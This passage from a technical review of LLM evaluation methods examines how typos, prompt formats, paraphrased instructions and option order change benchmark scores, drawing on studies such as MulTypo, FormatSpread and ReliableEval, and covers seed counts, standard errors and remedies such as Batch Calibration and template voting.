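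A short trial gives a first estimate of how many seeds are needed. To have about a 95 per cent chance of getting the average perturbed score within a chosen distance of its long-run value on the same questions, the tester needs roughly (1.96 × standard deviation/distance)² seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.76 points, that is three seeds for a distance of 1 point and nine for half a point. But five seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, whose true value could plausibly be from 0.5 to 2.2 points. At 2.2 points, the tester would need 19 seeds to get within 1 point.

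*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose how many versions of the prompts to test, instead of relying on so few runs. The tester runs one reference model on 100 versions, which may differ in the wording of the instructions, the order of the options or the layout, then draws many random subsets of each size and compares their results with those for all 100. The recommended number of versions is the smallest subset size at which 95 per cent of the subsets have an average within 1 point of the full average, with a similar condition for the variance.

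The number of versions needed depended on the model and the benchmark, so Lior and colleagues don't recommend a universal figure. Their reference model, Llama 3.3 70B, cost $420 to run, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the other commercial services. A cheaper model may work instead, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many versions as the 70B model and so gave a safe estimate. But that comparison covers only two models from the same family, and another developer's model might behave differently. The method also becomes unreliable when the number needed is close to 100, because a subset of 95 versions will nearly match the full 100 however much the scores vary.

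Testers can choose the number of reruns of an identical prompt in a similar way. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running 100 questions ten times each, then choosing the number of repeats by Miller's rule, which is to stop adding them once the remaining noise within questions is much smaller than the variation between questions. For refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run matched the most common label from 20 runs 92.5 per cent of the time. The most common label from three runs matched it 95 per cent of the time. Larsen's runs varied the sampling seed and the temperature, so they can't show how many sets of typos a tester needs.

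If a tester can do only a few runs, changing the prompt each time is usually more informative than repeating it. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from one to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. They also cite a test of GPT-4 as a judge, where six answers to the same prompt agreed with human verdicts 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent when the six answers were split between two orders of the options. For a typo test, this suggests running five seeds once each rather than one seed five times, as long as the tester also reruns the clean prompts to measure the noise floor.

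The number of runs doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for software engineering studies, recommends adding runs until the estimate reaches a precision chosen beforehand or the money runs out. The stopping rule has to depend on precision, such as reaching a standard error of 0.5 points. A tester who checked the p-value after every seed and stopped once it fell below 0.05 would have many chances of a false alarm, just like one who tried 36 perturbations.

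## Typing errors in many languages: the effect of task and error rate

How much accuracy a model loses to typos depends on the task, the language and the number of errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied all three in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They tested 18 open models in 12 languages on five tasks, with error rates ranging from one to seven typos per ten words.

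### How the generator makes a typo

Their generator, MulTypo, imitates a person typing on a physical keyboard:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the typo rate and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives the number of typos.
2. It picks a word at random. A word's chance is proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos. The program skips one-letter words and all numbers, including those written as words.
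3. It picks one of four errors. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a 28.25 per cent chance. Insertion has 15.25 per cent, because it is rarer in records of real typing.
4. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and the last letter is twice as likely as the second.
5. It makes the edit, checks that the edit doesn't undo an earlier one, and halves the word's weight before picking again.

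In "What best describes skin?", the square roots of the word lengths are 2, 2, 3 and 2, so "describes" has a 3 in 9 chance of getting the first typo. The table shows how each error could change that word.

| Error | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Use the key to the left or right on the same row | descrobes |
| Insertion | Add a neighbouring key | descriobes |
| Deletion | Leave out a letter | descrbes |
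| Transposition | Swap two adjacent letters that different hands type | descirbes |

The last rule excludes "decsribes", because a trained typist uses the left hand for both "s" and "c". Which keys are neighbours depends on the language's keyboard layout. For example, the key to the right of "t" is "y" on an English keyboard and "z" on a German one. Zhao and colleagues tested the four kinds of error only as a mixture, so we can't tell from their scores which kind lowers performance most.

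People judged 30 corrupted sentences in each language to test whether the typos looked real. Half the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that makes the same four types of error but ignores the keyboard layout. English readers judged 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 of the 15 naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, although more than half of the Georgian, Armenian and Bengali judges had only a basic knowledge of the language they judged.

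Sentences looked less natural as the typo rate rose, so the lowest rate, 10 per cent, is the closest to ordinary typing. The higher rates, 40 and 70 per cent, are better seen as stress tests. Zhao and colleagues don't relate any of the three to a measured human error rate, so even 10 per cent isn't an estimate of how often people make typos.

### What "10 per cent typos" means

MulTypo's rate is the number of typos per word, so rounding matters in short prompts. At 10 per cent, the four-word skin question should get 0.4 typos, which rounds to none, while at 40 per cent it gets two, rounded up from 1.6.

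Other generators apply the error rate to each character. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues give every character the same chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. A five-letter word has five chances of an error, so a rate of 10 per cent damages 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, of such words. The table shows the effect of different per-character rates on a text of 100 five-letter words.

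| Rate per character | Wrong letters | Words with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 25 | 23 |
| 10% | 50 | 41 |
| 30% | 150 | 83 |

A per-character typo rate of 10 per cent therefore damages about as many words as MulTypo does at 40 per cent. To match MulTypo's lowest rate, a tester would set a per-character generator to about 2 per cent.

### Which tasks lose the most

The five tasks were XNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), Belebele (questions about a short passage), a multilingual version of MMLU, MGSM (school maths problems) and translation. Zhao and colleagues put typos into the questions, the passages, the answer options and the three solved examples in each prompt, but not into the instructions.

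At a 10 per cent typo rate, the Qwen models' average score on Belebele fell from just over 50 per cent to about 45, while their XNLI score barely changed. Their MGSM score fell from about 40 per cent on clean text to about 27 at the highest typo rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks with several steps of reasoning are more fragile than classification. This is plausible because a misread word early in a maths problem can spoil every later step. But the researchers also cut off maths answers at 200 tokens, so a typo that only lengthened the model's working could have stopped it from reaching the answer.

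The contrast looks weaker in the results for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. Guessing gets about 33 per cent on XNLI and 25 per cent on the other two multiple-choice tasks, so the last column divides the loss by the part of the score above guessing.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Share of above-guessing score lost from 10% to 70% |
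|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 56% |
| Multilingual MMLU | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 66% |
| Belebele | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 29% |
| MGSM | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 28% |

The model's score fell the most on MGSM, by 15.0 points, compared with 12.6 on XNLI. But its XNLI score was much closer to chance to begin with, and heavy typos removed more than half of its advantage over guessing. The model is therefore robust to light typos on XNLI but may not be robust to heavy ones.

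The same experiment compared MulTypo with the naive generator and with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. On MGSM at the highest error rate, the model scored 38.8 per cent with MulTypo's errors, 16.4 with Wikipedia's and 12.0 with the naive ones. MulTypo had the mildest effect in 12 of the 15 comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues describe its effect as generally between the other two.

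They suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because their training data contained similar ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Wikipedia edits are also real. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which would make them harsher. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged. If the other two methods sometimes changed a quantity, that would help explain why the gap was much larger on maths than on anything else. Testers who use MulTypo should therefore treat the drops they measure as a low estimate.

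The researchers later added 60 competition problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 in five languages, and ran three Qwen3 models on them. Accuracy generally fell as the rate of typing errors rose. Small differences between languages mean little, because each problem is worth 1.7 points and rounding alone moved some models' AIME scores by several points in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

### Are larger models more robust?

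Zhao and colleagues report that larger models have smaller relative drops in score, especially in the Gemma and OLMo families. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned models at a 10 per cent typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages. The clean scores and the drops in points are calculated from the published perturbed scores and relative drops.

| Model | Clean score | Relative drop | Drop in points |
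|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.8 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.4 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 18.0 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.7 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 38.5 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.0 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

The drop in points shows no such trend. Gemma 3 12B lost almost exactly as many points as the 1B model, and its relative drop was smaller only because it started from a much higher score. The smallest models also had little accuracy to lose. The data support the claim that larger models still score higher with typos, but whether they also resist typos better depends on whether the drop is measured in points or relative to the starting score.

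Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on prompts without typos but didn't make the models more robust. The tuned Gemma models' scores on MGSM fell from about 48 to 33 per cent at the 40 per cent error rate. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as untuned ones, though they started from higher scores. The drop was also no smaller when the prompt contained one, three or five solved examples than when it contained none.

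The newest models in the study are Qwen3, from 2025, and the largest model tested has 13 billion parameters. Brittlebench, discussed below, tests the effect of typos on Claude and GPT-5.

### Which languages lose the most

The next table shows the relative drop at a 10 per cent typo rate. A minus sign means that the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 | Tasks missing from the average |
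|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | None |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | None |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% | None |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% | None |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | None |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% | MMLU |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% | XNLI |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% | MMLU and maths |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training data. Results from the five languages tested on all the tasks broadly support this, since Hindi had the largest drop of the five for Qwen3 and OLMo 2 and nearly the largest for Gemma 3. However, Qwen3's performance dropped more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic.

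The other three languages are harder to compare. Greek looks robust, but its average leaves out maths. Russian has plenty of training data, yet two of the three model families lost more than 10 per cent on Russian prompts, so the alphabet may matter separately from the amount of data. The study can't show whether it does, because it didn't vary one while holding the other constant.

Translation showed a similar pattern. Models handled typos better when translating from English than into it, and the difference was especially clear for Armenian and Georgian. Since the typos are in the source text, this suggests that models can repair misspelt English more easily than misspelt text in those two languages.

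MulTypo doesn't cover Chinese, because people usually type the sound of a Chinese word and then choose the characters from a list. Mistakes in this process tend to produce the wrong character, as in HELM's Chinese mixture. MulTypo also leaves out touchscreens and automatic correction, which can replace a misspelling with a correctly spelt but wrong word.

### Forty-one models, one set of typos

A model's score on prompts without typos doesn't reliably predict how much its score will drop when typos are added. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the robustness test, each model sorted 500 voice-assistant commands into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The typos were random substitutions, insertions and deletions, at a rate the paper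 doesn't give.

Ganesh and colleagues report drops in score as percentage points, but the figures must be percentages of each model's clean score. With 500 commands, any drop in percentage points would be a multiple of 0.2, and their figures of 1.3, 6.9, 11.7 and 25.9 are not. As percentages of the clean score, all four correspond to whole numbers of commands.

| Model | Right on clean text | Published drop | Net loss | Right with typos |
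|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 359 (71.8%) | 11.7 | 42 | 317 (63.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 321 (64.2%) | 6.9 | 22 | 299 (59.8%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 312 (62.4%) | 1.3 | 4 | 308 (61.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 259 (51.8%) | 25.9 | 67 | 192 (38.4%) |

Qwen2 had the best clean score of all 41 models. With typos, it lost ten times as many correct answers as Qwen2.5 but still got nine more commands right, because it started so far ahead. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5 for users who make typos because it lost fewer answers. A company that needs steady performance might prefer Qwen2.5, but on this evidence, one that only wants the most correct answers on misspelt commands has no reason to.

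All the perturbed results come from one set of typos, made with a seed of 0. This matters most for the smallest drop, because a few answers can change the comparison considerably. If Qwen2.5 had lost eight answers under another seed instead of four, Qwen2's loss would have been about five times as large as Qwen2.5's instead of ten times. Qwen2.5 also had the smallest drop among the 28 models that scored above 30 per cent on clean text, and chance usually contributes to the smallest drop in such a comparison. Ganesh and colleagues therefore describe the result as an observation under one seed, not a general guarantee. A new seed would not easily close the gap between 4 and 67 lost answers, but it could well change the order of models with similar drops.

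They also tested three other edits on the same 28 models. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 per cent on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Converting the text to lowercase had no effect on any model, most likely because the commands were already in lowercase.

### Split tokens and wrong letters

A typo usually splits a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens and gives the model the wrong letters. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the effect of the split by changing the tokens but not the text. For example, a model normally receives "probable" as one token, but its vocabulary also contains "prob" and "able", so the researchers can send those two tokens instead.

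The researchers split the same prompts into tokens in different ways and tested OLMo 2 7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. Even with greedy decoding, different splits of the same prompt led to different programs, some right and some wrong. The text was identical each time, so this is good evidence that splitting alone can cause a wrong answer. It can also cause a right one, since the model solved a few tasks only with an unusual split. On average, the model failed more often with unusual splits than with normal tokens, but the normal runs used random sampling, so this comparison is less exact.

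Jain and colleagues then compared these prompts with ones containing typos. They gave the model several attempts at each task, each with a different version of the prompt, and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved more tasks with typos than with unusual splits. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that typos do more than split tokens, because a changed word can point the model towards a different program. But the resplit prompts were also longer, so the typos may simply have disturbed fewer tokens. The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm from typos comes from splitting, although Kaplan and colleagues' results for Llama 2 suggest that the wrong letters cause some of the harm.

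### Following a typo through the model

Chan and colleagues perturbed 300 Wikipedia passages and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models. They compared each model's internal values, layer by layer, with those for the clean text. They also measured how much each model's continuation changed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

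At a 5 per cent rate, typos changed the smallest GPT-2's continuation by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.21 for random word replacements and 0.13 for synonyms. These rates are not equivalent, because the typo rate counts characters and the other two count words. A 5 per cent character rate damages about 23 per cent of five-letter words. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of words, the change was 0.57, so much of the apparent difference probably comes from counting characters rather than words.

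Typos and random character changes produced internal values in GPT-2 that were among the least similar to those from the clean text. The researchers point out that this comparison is flawed because a typo can add tokens, which moves every later word to a new position. The 50th value in one run may then belong to a different word from the 50th in the other, and this mismatch accounts for some of the measured difference.

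Attention heads are components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find out which heads matter, Chan and colleagues copied one head's output from a clean run into a perturbed run and measured how much the model recovered. Because this is an intervention, a recovery shows that the head affects the result. But the method requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens, and they used it only for replaced and shuffled tokens. Heads that tend to repeat the token they attend to gave the most recovery, with a correlation of 0.74 for replaced tokens on one of the two measures. Chan and colleagues don't claim that repeating tokens causes the recovery, since those heads may have more influence on the output in general. For typos, they describe how the model's internal values change but don't establish which changes cause wrong answers.

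### A model that reads bytes

Another way to study the cause is to build a model without a tokenizer. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one that splits text only at spaces. A small network turns the bytes of each word into a single vector. A large network processes the vectors, and another small one writes the next word byte by byte. A word with a typo still takes up one position and may get a vector close to that of the correct word.

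They trained this model and a conventional one at three sizes, with the same text and the same amount of computing for both. The largest conventional model had about 7 billion parameters. The two types had similar clean scores on most tasks, so their baselines can't easily explain why their scores dropped by different amounts.

The researchers then shuffled, replaced or deleted 10 per cent of the characters in each word of a prompt, or put the whole prompt in capitals. The byte-reading model lost less accuracy than the conventional model under every kind of edit and at every size. When the prompt was in capitals, the conventional model's accuracy dropped three times as much. One reason may be that a tokenizer gives "FOX" and "fox" different tokens, whereas the small network can learn how capital and lowercase letters correspond.

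Because the researchers trained both models themselves, this comparison is stronger evidence of cause than one between models from different companies. It shows that the design as a whole made the model more robust, but the use of bytes is not the only difference from the conventional model. The byte-based model also combines the letters of each word into one vector, and at the largest size its main network had 9.2 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the entire conventional model.

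Reading bytes alone may not be enough, since Altıntaş and colleagues' model with a byte tokenizer was barely more robust than average to typos and similar errors. That model received every byte as a separate token and had to combine them into words itself. Testing the word-by-word design with and without a tokenizer, at the same number of parameters, would show which feature provides the benefit.

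## Formatting and rewording: the same task in different templates

A template affects every question in a benchmark, whereas a typo affects only one. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed that details as small as a colon after a label can decide a model's score. In one test, Llama 2 7B had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. It scored 4.3 per cent when colons followed the labels "passage" and "answer", and 82.6 per cent without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

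### Defining and sampling a space of formats

A format is the layout of a template, without the wording of the instructions. Sclar and colleagues define formats with a small grammar in which each field has a label such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules set how the fields are joined and the options are numbered. The tester lists the allowed values for each part, and extra rules exclude unnatural combinations, such as a line break after every label but none between the fields.

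The table shows the skin question in three formats, with only two of its four options to save space. The arrows mark new lines.

| Case, separator and option labels | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Title case, colon, letters | Question: What best describes skin? ↵ (A) brittle ↵ (B) flexible ↵ Answer: |
| Capitals, dash, Roman numerals | QUESTION - What best describes skin? ↵ I. brittle ↵ II. flexible ↵ ANSWER - |
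| Lowercase, double colon, numbers | question:: What best describes skin? ↵ [1] brittle ↵ [2] flexible ↵ answer:: |

If a template has three parts and each can take three values, there are 27 possible formats. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) uses longer lists of options: four treatments of case, 15 separators, 16 ways to join fields, four gaps between a label and its number, five numbering styles and six kinds of bracket. If every combination were allowed, a multiple-choice question would have 115,200 formats, though some would differ only in their spaces.

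To sample a format, a program draws one random number for each part, as the simple typo routine did for the word, letter and replacement. The same three numbers from a seed of 0 would select the third case, the third separator and the second label style in the table, giving "question:: What best describes skin?" with options I and II. The program draws once for each template, not once for each question, and skips duplicates. Ten formats fit in a few lines, so a tester can print them in full beside the seed. Seleznyov and colleagues have published their code but don't give a seed in their paper.

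The usual summary is the spread, the highest score minus the lowest. Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 points. The largest spread, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. Sensitivity to format persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning.

Like a worst-case score, the spread depends on the number of versions tested. Going from 10 formats to 20 would increase it by at least 5 points on about 17 per cent of tasks. To search 320 formats efficiently, Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, which tries each format on a few questions and then tests those that look best or worst on more questions. Using it, they measured a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, and a maximum of 56.

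Changing one detail at a time doesn't reliably lead to a good format. When Sclar and colleagues made two successive changes, the score rose both times or fell both times in about 33 per cent of cases, as expected if the three scores were in random order.

### Why more questions don't remove the effect

With typos, each question gets its own random edit, so lucky and unlucky edits tend to cancel out over a large benchmark. A template that lowers the score by 5 points lowers it by about 5 points on 100 questions or 10,000. If a tester runs K randomly chosen templates on the same n questions, the standard error of the average score is roughly:

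standard error = √(τ²/K + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the score between templates, and σ² is the variance of the marks between questions. Adding questions reduces only the second term.

Seleznyov and colleagues' results supply realistic values for τ. On ten tasks, the average standard deviation between formats was 5.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0 for GPT-4.1. Both models got roughly 60 per cent of the questions right, which gives these standard errors in points:

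| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, one template | Llama 3.1 8B, ten templates | GPT-4.1, one template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Asking ten times as many questions with one template barely improves the estimate for Llama, while using ten templates on 1,000 questions more than halves the error.

A single template can also rank two models in the wrong order. In the same results, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 60.5 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 56.3, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 5.2 points between formats. If the format effects are independent and roughly normal, Llama would score higher under about 30 per cent of templates, even with unlimited questions. Averaging each model over ten templates would reduce the chance of a wrong order to about 4 per cent.

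Using the same template for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the template may suit one better than the other. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another. When Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant by McNemar's test. The test accounts for uncertainty about the questions but treats the template as fixed, so a low p-value doesn't show that the ranking would hold under another template.

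A tester could instead let each model use its best template, as a company would when building a product. *Mind Your Format* (2024), a study of 21 models, found that the best template often differs even between models of the same family. The tester should choose each model's template using questions that aren't in the final test, because the highest of ten scores is partly luck.

Drawing a new template for each question from a large space averages out template effects without adding runs. The effects are then independent across questions, as with typos. This gives a better average but no score for any single template, so it can't show which layouts fail. A typo test on such prompts would need to keep each question's template the same in the clean and perturbed runs.

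### Rewording the instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, and a member of the team checked every paraphrase. The checker accepted 2,186 of 2,429 paraphrases (90 per cent) for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 2,209 of 2,615 (84 per cent) for BIG-bench Hard, which has harder reasoning tasks. A second person checked 375 of the paraphrases, and both people accepted more than 85 per cent of them.

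The way GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases also affected how many were correct. On LMENTRY, 96 per cent were correct when it described the task and wrote new instructions in one step, but only 79 per cent when it did this in three steps. On BIG-bench Hard, the three-step method produced a slightly higher share of correct paraphrases.

Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that testers needn't check such paraphrases by hand. This is reasonable for an average over 200 versions, which a few bad paraphrases hardly affect, but risky for a spread or a worst-case score, which a single faulty instruction can determine.

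They then ran up to 16 models on the accepted paraphrases. To measure how well the rankings agreed, they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

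That example overstates the usual change, because the researchers picked the pair of paraphrases whose rankings disagreed most. With about 175 paraphrases per task, there are over 15,000 possible pairs. They also tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions, so some differences must be noise. But noise can't explain all of them, because a test across all the paraphrases found significant differences in performance on 21 of the 25 tasks. Changing even one word could have opposite effects on related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28 per cent on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 per cent.

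Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance went with less variation. They attribute the more stable results to technical terms and explicit commands. Some of the link may be arithmetic, because a score that averages 95 per cent has little room to vary.

### Ways to reduce the sensitivity

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with solved examples.

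**Batch Calibration** corrects a model that leans towards one answer under a particular format. For each option, it averages the log probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the option's log probability on each question. Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions and always gives "yes" the higher probability:

| Probability of "yes" | "Yes" after subtraction | "No" after subtraction | New answer |
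|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | −0.83 | Yes |
| 0.7 | −0.03 | 0.27 | No |
| 0.6 | −0.19 | 0.56 | No |

The calculation treats the general preference for "yes" as a fault of the format. If the right answer to all three questions is "yes", the calculation creates two errors. The method therefore does badly when some answers are much more common than others.

**Template Ensembles**, from *Mind Your Format*, run each question in several formats (five in this study) and average the probabilities. **Sensitivity-aware decoding** also runs each question several times, replacing 15 per cent of the prompt's tokens at random, and penalises answers whose probability varies a lot. **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of extra weights, here on the same tasks in many different formats.

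| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Template Ensembles | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA with varied formats | 1 of 8 | Higher |

Seleznyov and colleagues recommend Batch Calibration for general use, with the warning about uneven answers. Sensitivity-aware decoding isn't among their recommendations. Training on many formats with LoRA made the models more accurate but not much less sensitive, so a remedy's effect on sensitivity needs its own test. Adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions during training increased the spread and lowered accuracy compared with LoRA alone.

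Measured sensitivity also depends on how the model answers. On these short tasks, every model had a larger spread when it wrote its answer than when the scorer compared the probabilities of the options, so part of the apparent sensitivity may come from scoring. On long maths answers, the more stable method of choosing tokens varied by model, and one method could be twice as sensitive as the other.

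### What remained on larger models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, both from spring 2025, on ten of the tasks. Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities that Batch Calibration needs, so the researchers used a majority-vote version of Template Ensembles.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Average spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 |
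| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 with voting | 74.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with voting | 62.5% | 1.8 |

Voting reduced the average spread by 38 per cent for DeepSeek and 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, and lowered it in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It didn't reduce accuracy, probably because one bad format has less influence on a vote than on an average. For example, on a yes-or-no question, a model might give the right answer a probability of 55 per cent in four formats and only 5 per cent in the fifth. The average is 45 per cent, so averaging selects the wrong answer, while voting selects the right one by four to one.

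Without voting, the spread on some tasks was still 8 to 10 points, larger than the average. A spread of 1 or 2 points, however, may be mostly noise. If any two formats gave different results on 5 per cent of 1,000 questions, with gains and losses equally likely, ten formats would have a spread of about 1.5 points even if none was better than the others. Running one format ten times would show how much spread comes from reruns alone.

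The researchers conclude that scale improves robustness. The two larger models were clearly more stable than the small ones, but they were also trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference in stability either, since DeepSeek was more accurate than GPT-4.1 but had a larger spread.

### The order and labels of answer options

Changing the order of the options can show whether a model favours one position. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly in any order and picks A for the rest. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, it scores 70 per cent. It would score 100 per cent if the tester moved every right answer to A, and 60 per cent if the tester moved them all to D.

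Shuffling the options separately for each question would leave the score near 70 per cent and hide the preference, although many individual answers would change. A better test runs each question four times and moves every option along by one place each time, so the right answer appears once in each position. This model would get all four versions right on 60 per cent of questions, the share it knows. The answer key has to move with the options, or the test will record errors that the model didn't make.

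Labels are part of the shared template unless the tester varies them between questions. Sclar and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B with 500 formats on each of 31 tasks. On 45 per cent of the tasks, at least two numbering styles gave clearly different scores, in that the middle halves of their scores didn't overlap. The figure was 43 per cent for separators, 3 per cent for case and zero for the type of bracket. But brackets may matter for other models. The paper cites a post by the researcher Armen Aghajanyan, who saw an internal model gain 6 to 10 points on MMLU when the options began with "(A)" instead of "A".

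*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) makes a bigger change, comparing multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same question. A list of options can help a model choose an answer it couldn't produce without them, so a lower score on the open-ended version doesn't necessarily mean that the model is brittle.

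### Generating many templates

*PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that splits a prompt into its instruction, layout, solved examples and question, and lets the user choose which parts to vary. The tool can change the layout, paraphrase the instruction, add related text to the question, or change the number and order of the solved examples. The team has published outputs from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B for nine kinds of task, with 50 questions per task and up to 25 versions of each.

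One code example for PromptSuite sets a random seed of 42 but also uses a language model to write paraphrases, whose wording the seed doesn't control. The example also combines reworded instructions with typos in the text, so, as with HELM's mixture, it would be unclear which of them caused a change in the score.

PromptSuite's "formatting" category includes typos as well as changes to case, spacing and punctuation. Researchers need to choose the exact edits, rather than rely on the category's name, to separate the effect of a shared layout from the effect of errors in individual questions.

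### Why equivalent prompts produce different answers

Two studies from 2026 looked for the cause inside the models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, represent each prompt by a vector h of the model's internal values. For two prompts whose vectors are close together, the change in the log probability of the right answer has an approximate upper limit:

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

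The gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in the vector, and the last term is the distance between the two vectors. If the model moved the vectors of equivalent prompts closer together, the limit would shrink towards zero and the answers would have to agree.

Liu and Chu tested 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets, on models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller, but the upper limit still rose. The template usually affected the model's raw token scores more than the question did.

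A high limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one, and the approximation becomes less reliable as the vectors move apart. Liu and Chu therefore forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell consistently. This is better evidence of cause, but giving the later layers the same vector for both prompts itself makes similar answers likely. Their contrast with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together, is weaker evidence because they scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1. That limits any distance to 2, so a distance of 70 in the language model is on a different scale.

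Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied how words act in combination. In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean "beginner", which neither means alone. To measure such an interaction, the researchers mask words and compare the model's score for the right answer, expressed as log odds:

interaction = score with both words − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither

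For larger groups, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for every subset. In one example, the model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made it switch from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

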